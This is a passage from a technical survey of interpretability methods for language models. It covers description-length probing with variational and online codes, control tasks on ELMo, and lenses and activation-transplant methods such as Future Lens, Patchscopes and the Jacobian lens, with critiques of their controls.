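But Alice trained the decoder on labels that Bob has never seen, so he doesn't have it. If the codelength didn't count the decoder, she could train a huge perceptron until it had memorized every label, and the number of bits needed to send the labels would fall almost to zero. The codelength therefore has to include the decoder, and Voita and Titov give two ways to do this.

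### The variational code

The obvious method is to send the decoder's weights and then the labels. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a prior α, a distribution that says which weights are likely. If the decoder has m weights, θ is the full set of them, and Alice rounds each to a precision ε, then

two-part codelength = −log₂(α(θ) · εᵐ) + data cost

This is impractical for neural networks because their weights take too many bits to send. A perceptron with two hidden layers of 1,000 units has about two million weights, which would take over 30 million bits at 16 bits each. The uniform code needs only about 5 million bits to send part-of-speech tags for 950,000 words.

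Most weights don't need that much precision, because changing them slightly makes no difference to the predictions. The variational code takes advantage of this by training a distribution β over the weights, which is wide wherever precision doesn't matter. Alice draws a set of weights θ from β and sends it. That costs −log₂(α(θ) · εᵐ) bits, but her choice of which θ to draw can itself carry −log₂(β(θ) · εᵐ) bits of some other message, which Bob recovers once he can work out β. Subtracting these bits removes ε, and averaging over β gives

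variational codelength = D(β‖α) + average data cost for weights drawn from β

where D is the KL divergence in bits. For example, take a prior for each weight that is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A weight centered on 1 costs 3.3 bits if β has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 10.0 bits if it has a standard deviation of 0.001. A weight whose distribution is the same as the prior costs nothing.

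The variational code includes the bits needed to specify the weights precisely enough and to correct the errors that remain. Voita and Titov use a prior that favors weights of zero, so training also removes units that take more bits to describe than they save.

### The online code

Alice can avoid sending any weights if Bob trains an identical decoder himself. They agree on the decoder's form, its initial weights and the training procedure, and divide the labels into blocks:

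1. Alice sends the first block with the uniform code.
2. Both of them train a decoder on all the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses that decoder to send the next block.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until Bob has every label.

With t₁ labels in the first block, and qₖ for the decoder trained on all the blocks before block k,

online codelength = t₁ · log₂K + Σₖ −log₂ qₖ(labels in block k)

where the sum starts at the second block. The cost of the decoder is now in the poor predictions it makes while it is still learning.

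Suppose there are 1,000 labels that cost 10 bits each under the uniform code, and Alice sends them in blocks of 100, 300 and 600:

| Labels in block | Decoder A, bits per label | Decoder A, total | Decoder B, bits per label | Decoder B, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 300 | 4 | 1,200 | 9 | 2,700 |
| 600 | 2 | 1,200 | 5 | 3,000 |
| All 1,000 | | 3,400 | | 6,700 |

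The uniform code would take 10,000 bits. B's code is almost twice as long as A's because B learns more slowly, even if the two end up equally accurate when trained on all 1,000 labels.

Voita and Titov estimate the decoder's share of an online code by subtracting the loss of a decoder trained on all the data from the code's length. If A and B both finish with a loss of 1 bit per label, their shares are 2,400 and 5,700 bits. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, instead subtract the final decoder's loss on fresh data. The choice matters when a decoder memorizes noise. If every example has its own random label, a large perceptron can bring its training loss to zero, and nearly the whole code then counts as the decoder's share. On fresh data the same perceptron does no better than chance, so the difference is about zero or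 lower. The fresh-data version is better for judging a lens because it counts only what the decoder has learned that carries over to new text.

### Codelengths for real and random tags

Voita and Titov repeated the control-task experiment on ELMo, in which each word type gets a random tag. Their decoder was the perceptron with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, which Hewitt and Liang had found to be unselective. The accuracies differ slightly from the earlier ones because Voita and Titov used the test set and Hewitt and Liang the development set. Each cell gives the real task and then the control task, with codelengths in thousands of bits (kbits):

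| ELMo layer | Accuracy, percent | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0 the decoder is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, yet the random tags take a longer code. Layer 0 gives a word the same vector in every context, which is enough to look up the word's random tag but not to tell whether "run" is a noun or a verb. This limits accuracy on the real tags. The random tags still take a longer code because they follow no pattern, so the decoder has to learn each word's tag separately.

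Codelength and accuracy arguably measure different things, though Voita and Titov describe codelength as correct here and accuracy as wrong. The word vectors determine the random tag more reliably than the real one, but a decoder has to learn more to find the random tag.

At layer 1, the variational code for random tags is 5.5 times as long as the code for real ones. Encoding the real tags from this layer takes about 0.09 bits per word, compared with 5.5 bits for the uniform code. Codelength also ranks layer 1 above layer 2 for parts of speech, as do the conditional gains that Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues measured, whereas selectivity reversed the order. The ranking by accuracy depends on the random seed. Layer 1 was ahead by 97.48 to 97.31 percent with one seed and behind by 97.38 to 97.48 percent with another. The codelengths of the two layers stayed well apart across all five seeds.

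The codes for random tags are longer in deeper layers, probably because word identity becomes harder to read. Comparing real and control codelengths therefore has the same weakness as selectivity when layers differ in how clearly they encode word identity.

The variational code also shows how large a decoder each task needs. These are the inputs and hidden units that remained after training:

| ELMo layer | Real task | Control task |
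|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 1,024 – 1,000 – 1,000 | 1,024 – 1,000 – 1,000 |
| 0 | 406 – 33 – 49 | 427 – 214 – 137 |
| 1 | 664 – 55 – 35 | 824 – 272 – 260 |
| 2 | 750 – 75 – 41 | 815 – 308 – 481 |

At layer 1, the decoder has about 40,000 weights left after training on the real tags and 307,000 after training on the random ones. The training shrinks the decoder automatically, whereas Hewitt and Liang had shrunk theirs by hand.

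Voita and Titov then tried ten decoder settings, with one or two hidden layers and widths from 50 to 1,000. At layer 0, control accuracy was higher than real accuracy in eight of the ten, but the control code was longer in all ten. At layer 1, the online code for real tags stayed between 87 and 96 kbits. The control code varied much more, from 477 to 790 kbits, because narrow decoders have difficulty memorizing the table. The control code was therefore longer in every setting, but the ratio between the two codes depended on the decoder's size. All ten decoders were ReLU perceptrons, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with a different kind of decoder.

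### Codelengths for trained and random networks

A separate experiment used seven tasks from Tenney and colleagues and compared ELMo with a copy that had random weights above the word vectors. The table gives three of the tasks, with the first contextual layer for both networks:

| Task and measure | Word vectors | Random network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, accuracy | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 |
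| Parts of speech, online code | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Parts of speech, variational code | 483 | 273 | 209 |
| Constituents, accuracy | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 |
| Constituents, online code | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Constituents, variational code | 1,181 | 877 | 603 |
| Coreference, accuracy | 89.9 | 90.7 | 92.9 |
| Coreference, online code | 60 | 65 | 51 |
| Coreference, variational code | 57 | 55 | 50 |

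For parts of speech, the two networks' accuracies differ by only 2.1 points, while the random network's online code is 53 percent longer. Voita and Titov take this as a sign that codelength is more informative than accuracy. But the error rates, 4.3 and 2.2 percent, differ by nearly a factor of two, so much of the contrast comes from comparing accuracies close to 100 percent. The reversal at layer 0 in the control-task experiment is stronger evidence for codelength, because no rescaling of accuracy would produce it.

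They also conclude that the random network gains at most half as much from context as the trained one. On the first contextual layer, this holds for compression ratios (the uniform codelength divided by the actual one) in the online code. It fails in the variational code on parts of speech, where the random network's ratio rises 59 percent as much as the trained network's. It also fails in the online code when the gain is measured in bits. On the same task, the trained network saves 270 kbits over the word vectors and the random network saves 168, or 62 percent as much. Ratios exaggerate differences between short codes, so it's better to report bits.

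The two codes agree less closely than the paper suggests. For constituents, the random network achieves 12 percent of the trained network's saving in the online code and 53 percent in the variational code. On coreference at the second contextual layer, the online code is shorter for the trained network (55 kbits, against 65 for the random one), while the variational code is slightly shorter for the random network (54.3 kbits, against 56.8). Perhaps a decoder can describe the random network's features compactly once it has found them, but needs many examples to find them. When the two codes disagree, a paper should report both.

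The size of the pruned decoder barely distinguishes the trained network from the random one. For parts of speech, its two hidden layers kept 42 and 172 units on the trained network, and 50 and 228 on the random one.

### A codelength for a lens

The labels in these experiments come from a short list, whereas a lens learns to match the model's whole output distribution p. The experimenter therefore has to turn each p into a single label. Sampling one token from p stays closest to the usual loss, since its expected cost is

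expected bits = H(p) + D(p‖q)

where q is the lens's distribution and H(p) is the entropy of the model's output. The entropy is the same for every lens, so comparisons depend only on the divergence. The lens has to train on the sampled tokens too, because Bob receives nothing else. If it trained on the full distributions, he would be getting information that the code hasn't counted.

Using the model's top token as the target narrows the measurement to how easily the lens can find that token. It also removes the entropy term, which makes the numbers easier to read. The result still differs from top-token agreement, because a lens that ranks the right token first with a probability of 0.3 scores 1.7 bits rather than zero.

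With GPT-J's vocabulary of 50,400 tokens, the uniform code uses 15.6 bits per token. Almost any lens will look good by comparison, because token frequencies alone save several bits. The useful baselines are online codes for a bias-only decoder and a bigram table on the same blocks. Codes for the control task and a random-model lens can also use those blocks.

Voita and Titov end the first block at 0.1 percent of the data and put each later boundary at about twice the one before, so the last block is the second half of the data. The training sets, the largest of which is half the data, together add up to about the size of the full dataset, so training all the decoders takes roughly as long as training one on everything. For a lens, each boundary should fall between documents. Otherwise the lens trains on the start of a text and is then scored on the rest of it.

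Voita and Titov's standard training also decides when to stop using a validation set of about 40,000 labels, while their first block has only about 950. Bob needs the validation labels to reproduce the training, but the code length doesn't include them. A stopping rule fixed in advance avoids this problem. The whole code should then be run with several seeds and document orders, using the same orders for every lens.

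### Choices that change a codelength

The variational code depends on the prior, and *Pareto Probing* warns that an experimenter can always "hack" the prior to favor some probes over others. More generally, *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that a family of models does not determine a code by itself, because someone must also choose how to build the code from it.

The online code needs no prior over the weights, but its length depends on the optimizer and the order of the examples. Donoway and colleagues point out that a higher learning rate can make early predictions worse, and so lengthen the code, while reaching a lower final loss. Alice can try many settings and keep the shortest code, as long as she tells Bob which setting she chose. If she chooses from an agreed list of 100, this adds only 6.6 bits.

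The amount of data matters more, because it can change which representation has the shortest code. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, measured online codes for parts of speech on ELMo, using the same decoder as Voita and Titov. With 461 labels, the word vectors had the shortest code, 12 percent shorter than layer 1's. With 474,838 labels, the word vectors' code was 76 percent longer than layer 1's. Whitney and colleagues therefore propose choosing a target loss and adding up only the loss above it. For a target of 0.1, layer 1 needed about 238,000 labels and layer 2 about 475,000, while the word vectors never reached the target. By this method, there was too little data to judge the word vectors, whereas ordinary codelengths would still give a ranking.

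More data also makes it easier for the decoder to do the computation itself. Whitney and colleagues describe a task where the label indicates whether an unknown subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. They compare two representations, a noisy copy of the answer and the raw input bits. The noisy answer gives the shorter code when labels are scarce. Once there are many more labels than input bits, a decoder can work out the subset, and the raw bits give the shorter code even though the decoder has to compute the answer from them.

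The exclusive-or of two bits is the smallest case of this. A relu decoder that learns the rule quickly will have a short code even if the model never computed the answer, because codelength measures how simple the rule is, not whether the model or the decoder applied it. When the four combinations are equally common, the best a linear decoder can do is give both answers a probability of 1/2, which uses one bit per label and so provides no compression. But if the model has written the exclusive-or along its own direction, the linear code is short. A codelength therefore means little unless the reader knows which decoder family produced it.

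Different models can also have the same codelength. In *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021) removed increasing numbers of weights from CoVe, a recurrent network trained to translate English into German, and measured online codes for labeling constituents. Versions with translation losses from 1.9 to 2.5 had indistinguishable codelengths, but beyond that range worse models had longer codes. CoVe's activations include fixed word vectors that the pruning did not change, which may have hidden some of the damage. Even so, equal codelengths are weak evidence that two models have learned the same things.

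### Frontiers, usable information and recent uses

A codelength adds errors and complexity together at a fixed rate. *Pareto Probing* measures them separately by training many decoders and plotting accuracy against complexity. A decoder is on the frontier if no other decoder is both simpler and more accurate, and the area under the frontier summarizes the result. One of the paper's measures of complexity is how well a decoder can memorize its training data when the labels are shuffled.

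On English dependency parsing, the area was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText's word vectors. On parts of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, with a different measure of complexity, fastText beat BERT at every level. Plotting the full curve is useful for a lens because it shows whether a nonlinear decoder is better at every size or only when it is large. The online code, however, can compare any two decoder families without a separate measure of complexity.

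Usable information compares the lowest losses a decoder family can reach with and without the activation, so it leaves out the effort of learning. If training finds the best decoder in the family, the bits saved per label, relative to a baseline without the activation, approach the usable information as the dataset grows, because the bits used to learn the decoder are spread over more labels. A codelength on a huge dataset is therefore a poor measure of effort unless the experimenter also reports the decoder's share of the bits.

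Recent papers mostly use the online code. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) tested methods that score how much each word in a prompt influenced the answer. They trained decoders to tell from the five highest scores whether a model had answered from a supplied passage or from memory, and reported the online code in bits per label. They added this measure because mutual information, their other measure, does not penalize complexity. The two measures showed similar trends, so the penalty made little difference there.

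In *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026) trained linear decoders on a small version of Chronos-Bolt, Amazon's time-series forecasting model, to classify a sine wave's frequency as above or below a threshold. In all of the model's four decoder blocks, the online code was almost 100 percent shorter than the uniform code. At the output layer the reduction was smaller, especially for low frequencies, and accuracy ranged from 86 to 99.5 percent.

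With random labels, the codes were no shorter than the uniform code, and Pagani and colleagues take this as confirmation that the probes are selective. However, they appear to have drawn a new label for each example, so the control can detect leaked data but not memorization.

### Pretrained decoders

Both codes count only what Alice sends, so they leave out anything Bob already has, including the decoder's initial weights. This is harmless if those weights are random. But a decoder built from a pretrained language model starts with a great deal of knowledge, and none of it adds to the codelength.

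Suppose 200 activations each identify a country and nothing else, and the labels are the capitals, each a single token in GPT-J's vocabulary. A decoder with random initial weights can't predict one country's capital from the others, so Alice has to send the whole table, which takes up to 3,100 bits. A pretrained decoder that can already read the countries may need only a few labels to establish that the task is capitals, after which Alice can send the rest in almost no bits. This reduction of about 3,000 bits looks the same as one from activations that contain the capitals, but here the decoder supplied them.

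Donoway and colleagues use this effect to test whether fine-tuning brings out an ability that a model already has or teaches it a new one. A model that already has the ability needs less information from the labels. In their experiments, first teaching a model multiplication in a different notation reduced the information it needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. The comparison is useful when the model being trained is the object of study. In interpretability work, however, the prior knowledge belongs to the decoder, so a short code may reflect what the decoder already knew and be mistaken for evidence about the activation.

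Lenses also get some pretrained weights without having to learn them, because they use the model's own unembedding, which has 206 million entries in GPT-J. This is easier to defend, since the unembedding is part of the studied model and every lens in a comparison can use the same one. But it makes comparisons with a direct map to the vocabulary unfair, because the direct map has to learn those weights from the labels.

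Including the pretrained weights in the code length doesn't work well. Even at one bit per weight, a decoder with 8 billion weights would add 8 billion bits, far more than the labels require in most experiments. Centering the variational code's prior on the pretrained weights avoids this, but then the weights that training doesn't change once again add no bits.

A better solution is to give the same pretrained decoder a different input and compare the codelengths. In the example, the decoder could receive the country's name as text instead of the activation, with the same labels, blocks and training. If the code from the name is just as short, the activation may have held only the country. If the code from the activation is clearly shorter, and the decoder had enough training to use both inputs well, the activation makes the answer easier to find than the name does.

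## Decoding with the model's own later layers

An experimenter trains all the decoders discussed so far except the logit lens. But the studied model's own later layers are already a decoder. They turn the activations of the layer under study into a prediction, and they learned to do so during the model's training, without the experimenter's labels. If a trained lens returns "Paris" from an activation and the later layers never produce "Paris" from it, the word may well have come from the lens.

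This comparison is limited because the later layers also compute. An activation that identifies only France will still yield "Paris" if a later layer looks up the capital, and an activation that carries two bits will yield their exclusive-or if a later layer computes it. A positive result therefore shows that the model's later layers can compute the content from this activation, not that the model had already computed it by the layer under study. A negative result is also inconclusive, because the later layers may use some content only in particular contexts.

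Running the later layers on the original prompt only reproduces the model's usual output. Those layers also use attention to read from other positions, so the answer may not come from the activation being studied. To isolate the activation, researchers either copy it into an unrelated prompt or approximate the later layers with a single matrix.

### Transplants in Future Lens

Pal and colleagues tried trained linear decoders and transplants on GPT-J, a 28-layer model. Each decoder had to predict GPT-J's output N positions ahead from a single activation. N = 0 is the ordinary next token, N = 1 is the one after it, and N = 3 is the furthest position they tested.

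The text came from the Pile, the dataset GPT-J was trained on. The linear decoders were trained on 100,000 sampled tokens and tested on another 1,000, with an average of about 535 tokens of context each. Every sample came from a position where GPT-J had correctly predicted the next token, so the results apply to fairly predictable text.

The two linear decoders are the direct and indirect forms of the future-token lens. The other two methods run GPT-J itself on a different prompt. The fixed-prompt method uses a generic phrase such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about". At the chosen layer, the experimenters replace the activation of the phrase's last token with the one from the original text, and GPT-J's later layers continue from there.

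The learned-prompt method replaces the phrase with ten trained vectors, 40,960 numbers in all, while GPT-J's weights stay frozen. Training adjusts these vectors so that the output after the transplant matches GPT-J's original output at N = 1. The method trains a separate prompt for each layer, using 10,000 of the training tokens.

The learned prompt did best at layer 14. Pal and colleagues break down the N = 1 results at that layer by type of token, and weighting their figures for short and long tokens gives these overall accuracies:

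| Decoder | Trained parameters | Accuracy at N = 1, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct linear map | 206 million | 25 |
| Indirect linear map | 17 million | 25 |
| Fixed prompt | None | 20 |
| Learned prompt | 40,960 | 49 |

The bigram table scored 20.1 percent, about the same as the fixed prompt and less than half the learned prompt's score. At N = 3, the best method still reached 46.9 percent, while the other three ranged from 14.7 to 36.5 percent. On names that span several tokens, the learned prompt's accuracy was 44, 42 and 37 percent at N = 1, 2 and 3. Its accuracy at N = 1 also rose with the model's confidence, from 26 percent when confidence was below 30 percent to 95 percent when confidence was above 90 percent.

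Pal and colleagues conclude that the middle layers encode information about later tokens, and that GPT-J's own parameters make this information easier to access. If so, the linear decoders missed content that the model can use, which is the opposite of the usual worry about trained decoders. But the comparison is unfair because the decoders did not all receive the same input.

### The missing control

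To test a transplant at N = 1, Pal and colleagues add the next token of the original text after the transplanted activation. At N = 3 they add the next three:

linear decoder: activation → output N positions ahead

transplant: prompt + activation + the N tokens in between → output N positions ahead

In the Madison Square Garden example, the transplant run receives "New" as well as the activation at "in", and any language model is fairly likely to continue "New" with "York". The added text may also be why the best accuracy hardly falls with distance. Tokens further ahead should be harder to predict, but the transplant run receives one more token of the true text for each step ahead.

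The bigram table does not settle how much the extra tokens contribute. Pal and colleagues don't say whether it starts from the current token or the next one, and even a table that starts from the next token is a much weaker predictor than GPT-J with a trained prompt. The missing control is the same run without the transplant:

gain from the activation = loss without the transplant − loss with it

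Both runs should receive the same tokens in between. The control also needs its own learned prompt, because the original one was trained to work with a transplanted activation.

Pal and colleagues report no such baseline, but their accuracy at layer 28 is equivalent to one. A transplanted activation can influence later positions only through attention in the layers above it. Layer 28 has no layers above it, so for N = 1 or more a transplant there has no effect, and the prediction depends only on the learned prompt and the tokens in between. For these values of N, accuracy peaks in the middle layers, so the transplant does add something. The amount it adds is the difference between peak accuracy and accuracy at layer 28, which Pal and colleagues do not discuss.

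A simpler fix is to let the transplant run generate its own tokens. It then has to produce "New" before it can produce "York", so it can't rely on the original text for the first word.

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, do this and include the control. They used Llama 3.2 3B to write texts of several paragraphs and saved its activations at a paragraph break. They then gave the model a prompt containing only a paragraph break, replaced its activations there with the saved ones, and let it write up to 128 tokens. An embedding model scored how similar the result was to the original next paragraph:

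| What the model received | Similarity |
|---|---|
| The blank prompt | 0.20 |
| The blank prompt with the transplant | 0.43 |
| The blank prompt with five tokens of the original paragraph | 0.50 |
| The full original context | 0.82 |

The transplant helped somewhat less than revealing five tokens of the original paragraph. Some of that gain is trivial, because the transplant includes the last layer, which already determines the first word. Pochinkov and colleagues' one-token baseline is therefore a fairer comparison. They also exchanged activations between two prompts one layer at a time. Exchanging a middle layer changed similarity by 0.15 to 0.25, while exchanging the output layer changed it by about 0.1, an effect they attribute to the first word.

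They also trained a linear map from the activations to the embedding space of SONAR, a separate model that turns text into vectors and back. This method had a higher similarity score, 0.55, and 76 percent of its paragraphs were on a related subject, compared with 43 percent for the transplant. But only 3 percent matched the original in moderate detail, versus 15 percent for the transplant. This may be because the map and SONAR's decoder fill in text typical of the subject, which raises the scores for topic but not for detail.

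Even a well-controlled transplant doesn't show that the model prepared the later words in advance. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes "pre-caching", where a model computes features because they will be useful later, from "breadcrumbs", where features for the current prediction also happen to help with later ones. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) trained linear decoders on Gemma 2 to predict tokens up to five positions ahead. The more a feature looked pre-cached, the less these decoders relied on it, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation. If that explanation is right, the activation at "in" may hold features for predicting "New", and the decoder infers "York" from them.

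### Patchscopes

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) turned transplants into a general method. The experimenter chooses the second prompt, the model that runs it, the position and layer that receive the activation, and an optional map to apply to the activation before inserting it. The logit lens is the special case in which the activation goes straight to the last layer with no map.

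They acknowledge that the layers after the transplant can add information. But the transplant separates the activation from its original prompt, so nothing else from that prompt can reach the answer.

One experiment tested how early in the layers a model's next-token prediction is available. The second prompt consisted of random tokens, each followed by an arrow and the same token again, and ended with a placeholder that received the transplanted activation. This encouraged the model to repeat whatever the activation represented. The experiment used four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. From layer 10 upwards, the method matched the model's final prediction more often than the logit lens or an affine lens did. In the first ten layers, all the methods did poorly, and the affine lens was slightly ahead.

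Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this affine lens a tuned lens, but they fit it by least squares to the final activation instead of training it to match the output distribution. More importantly, the transplant can use all the later layers to finish the prediction, while the affine lens has only one matrix. The result therefore shows only that the activation usually held enough information for the later layers to reach the prediction without the rest of the prompt, not that the prediction was complete at layer 10.

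A second experiment extracted facts. GPT-J read a sentence mentioning, say, the United States, and the activation at the end of the name went into a prompt such as "The largest city in x", in place of "x". The comparison was a linear probe trained on the same activations. These are six of the twelve tasks, with accuracies in percent averaged over the source layers:

| Task | Probe | Transplant |
|---|---|---|
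| Company's CEO | 5.0 | 47.8 |
| Food from a country | 5.1 | 63.8 |
| Country's currency | 17.7 | 51.0 |
| Phase of a substance | 73.8 | 91.9 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 53.8 | 46.3 |
| Category of an object | 65.6 | 54.8 |

The transplant did significantly better than the probe on six of the twelve tasks and significantly worse on one, but the scoring favored the transplant. It counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in 20 generated tokens for at least one target layer, and GPT-J has 28 layers, while the probe had only one guess. The phase of a substance has only a few plausible answers, so naming the right one at least once in 28 attempts is not very hard.

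The probe could also choose only among answers from its training data, and half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples. Since companies rarely share a CEO, the probe had almost no chance of naming the CEO of a company it hadn't trained on. The experiment kept only facts that GPT-J could already produce, including the CEOs' names. The large gap on CEOs therefore mostly reflects the information already stored in each decoder.

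As with other pretrained decoders, the obvious control is to give GPT-J the company's name as text instead of the activation. A second is to transplant the activation from a different company's name and count how often the original answer still appears, which measures how lenient the scoring is.

Comparing layers gives better evidence. Given activations from "Diana, Princess of Wales", Vicuna 13B described a country in the United Kingdom at layers 1 and 2, a title at layers 4 and 5, and Diana herself at layer 6. The model could have supplied the fact that Wales is in the United Kingdom, but the shift from Wales to Diana suggests that the activation identified her by layer 6. However, transplanting at each later layer also left the model one fewer layer to run.

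Transplants can produce answers that the model normally fails to give. Ghandeharioun and colleagues collected 46 two-step questions, such as who runs the company that created Visual Basic, for which Vicuna 13B could answer each step separately. The model answered 20 percent of the full questions directly and 36 percent when told to think step by step. It answered 50 percent when the activation for the intermediate answer was moved into the second step, again counting a question as answered if any combination of layers worked. An auditor who found the right CEO this way would be wrong to conclude that the model had worked it out in the original prompt.

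### Retained final layers and the coda lens

An experimenter can also feed an activation from an earlier layer directly into the model's last few layers. This decoder falls between the logit lens, which keeps none of the later layers, and a full transplant, which keeps them all. But the last few layers don't normally receive activations from that early in the model.

Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model, has a set of final layers that are easy to separate. Its text passes through two opening layers, then repeatedly through a core of four layers, and finally through two closing layers called the coda. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, ran the core 16 times and read the activations after each layer with the logit lens and with a coda lens:

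coda lens = softmax(U · norm(C(norm(h))))

Here C is the coda. On 100 simple arithmetic questions, the two lenses gave very different tokens for the same activations. After the fourth core layer, nearly all of the coda lens's top five tokens were numbers or the beginnings of numbers, while the logit lens returned words such as "unity" and "friendships". The pattern was the opposite after the first core layer, where in one example the logit lens returned mostly numbers and the coda lens returned words such as "answer" and "clarification".

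This is probably because the coda normally receives only the output of the fourth core layer, so it has never learned to read the others. A test that uses later layers can therefore miss content that another decoder finds. The logit lens found numbers after the first core layer that the model's own final layers could not decode. It has no trained parts of its own, so those numbers did not come from a decoder that an experimenter had trained.

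The coda lens's two layers also contain attention, so its output at the last position can draw on activations at earlier positions. A lens trained on a single activation should not have to match what the coda lens gets from those earlier positions.

Lu and colleagues then looked for signs that Huginn reasons in steps. For a question such as 2 × 3 + 1, they expected the intermediate result, 6, to rise in the rankings before the answer, 7. On 67 questions that Huginn got right, the two rose together and the answer stayed ranked above the intermediate result. They took this as a lack of evidence for step-by-step reasoning, but acknowledged that their lenses might have missed it.

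### The average derivative of the later layers

The Jacobian lens does not run the later layers on the activation at all. It measures how a small change to an activation would change the final layer, then uses the average effect as a decoder. To see how this works, ignore other positions for a moment and write the final activation as a function R of hₗ. For a small change δ,

R(hₗ + δ) ≈ R(hₗ) + R′(hₗ) · δ

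R′ is the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which entry i of the final activation changes with entry j of hₗ. Each layer outputs its input plus an update F, so its Jacobian is the identity I plus F′, the derivative of the update. By the chain rule, the later layers together have the Jacobian

R′ = (I + F′ₙ) · … · (I + F′ₗ₊₁)

If every F′ is zero, this is just the identity, which gives the logit lens.

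In a real model, a change at one position also affects later positions, and the size of the effect depends on the prompt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* therefore averages over many prompts, over the position t of the activation, and over every position t′ from t onwards:

Jₗ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t

Jacobian lens = softmax(U · norm(Jₗhₗ))

Gurnee and colleagues average over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens to separate the model's general tendency to output a word from the way it uses that word in one prompt. Each passage takes one backward pass per entry of the final activation. The method uses no labels and minimizes no loss. Ten passages were enough to beat the other lenses in their tests, and more data improved the results only modestly.

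In the exclusive-or example, suppose the later layers compute the answer as a + b − 2ab. Its derivative with respect to a is 1 − 2b, which is +1 when b is 0 and −1 when b is 1. If b is 1 half the time, the average is zero, so the Jacobian lens does not show the answer until a layer has written it into the stream. But if b is 1 one time in ten, the average is 0.8, and the lens counts bit a as evidence for the answer. Averaging thus removes steps whose effect depends on the context and keeps those that usually push in the same direction, which could include a strong enough association between France and Paris.

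The Jacobian lens also omits a constant. To approximate the model's output, it would need the rest of the expansion, including the value of R at some typical activation. Without these terms, it cannot output a learned constant, as the tuned lens can in early layers, but its result is also not an estimate of the model's output. This affects how to test it.

The average can hide large differences between positions. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the largest derivatives occur where the source and target positions are the same, and at a few positions that affect or respond to many others. It proposes using only the position pairs with the largest derivatives. Gurnee and colleagues tried several other variants, such as holding attention patterns fixed, and got fairly consistent results.

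### Intermediate concepts and skipping ahead

*J-Space* (2026) compares two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The model presumably has to identify the spider before it can continue with "eight legs". The Jacobian lens's top word was "spiders" at layers 22 to 24, followed by words such as "legs" and "claws" at later layers. The logit lens showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

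Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Claude models with six sets of prompts, covering multi-step facts, associations, translation, order of operations in arithmetic, rhyming poetry and misspelled words. Each prompt requires the model to compute a known intermediate concept that neither appears in the prompt nor is the next token. The researchers read each lens at one chosen position and counted the concept as recovered if it was among the top k words at any layer. They combined the results for different values of k into one score.

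The Jacobian lens recovered the most concepts on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step facts and associations and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens did worst and recovered almost no concepts on associations and poetry. The next token in those two sets was a period or a line break, which contains no information about the concept.

They describe the tuned lens as skipping ahead to the output. On a question that leads from a color to Mars to "red", the Jacobian lens returned "color", "Mars" and "red" in that order. The logit lens found "Mars" and "red" but returned word fragments in the first 58 percent of the model. The tuned lens returned "red" from 38 percent of the way through. "Mars" also appeared in its rankings at some layers, but output words ranked above it.

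The order reversed when the lenses were compared on how well they predicted the model's next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, as expected from its training, and the Jacobian lens was worst, with a higher divergence than the logit lens through most of the model. A low loss against the final output is therefore poor evidence that a lens shows what the model represents at a given layer.

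Gurnee and colleagues explain the difference by calling the tuned lens's objective correlational and the Jacobian lens causal. A least-squares version of the tuned lens makes this more precise. It uses the matrix

A = Cov(h_final, hₗ) · Cov(hₗ)⁻¹

where Cov denotes covariance. By a result called Stein's lemma, this matrix would equal the average Jacobian at the same position if activations were Gaussian and the final activation depended only on hₗ. Neither condition holds in a transformer. In particular, attention brings in information from other positions, and hₗ is often correlated with that information before it arrives. Least squares gives hₗ credit for the correlation, whereas the derivative holds the other positions fixed.

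For example, the activation at the end of a question about the color of Mars might show only that the answer is a color. If the answer to such questions is usually "red", the tuned lens can return "red" before attention has brought any information about Mars to that position. Gurnee and colleagues describe much the same behavior, in which the tuned lens predicts what kind of token will come next and then returns the most likely token of that kind.

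The comparison counts a concept as recovered if a lens returns it at any layer. This gives each lens many attempts and favors a lens whose top words change from layer to layer over one that keeps returning the answer. It would help to count how often each lens wrongly returns concepts from other prompts. The test also covers only single-token concepts that the researchers expected. It supports using the Jacobian lens to look for intermediate steps, but doesn't give an error rate for unexpected words.

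### Replications and the choice of metric

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he calls the comparison between lenses persuasive and says he would rather use the Jacobian lens than the logit lens in practice, partly because it takes little compute.

An independent test on GPT-2 Small and Medium seemed to show the opposite. It first measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own top next-token prediction, over 60 prompts. The logit lens ranked that token higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 passages instead of 30 made no real difference.

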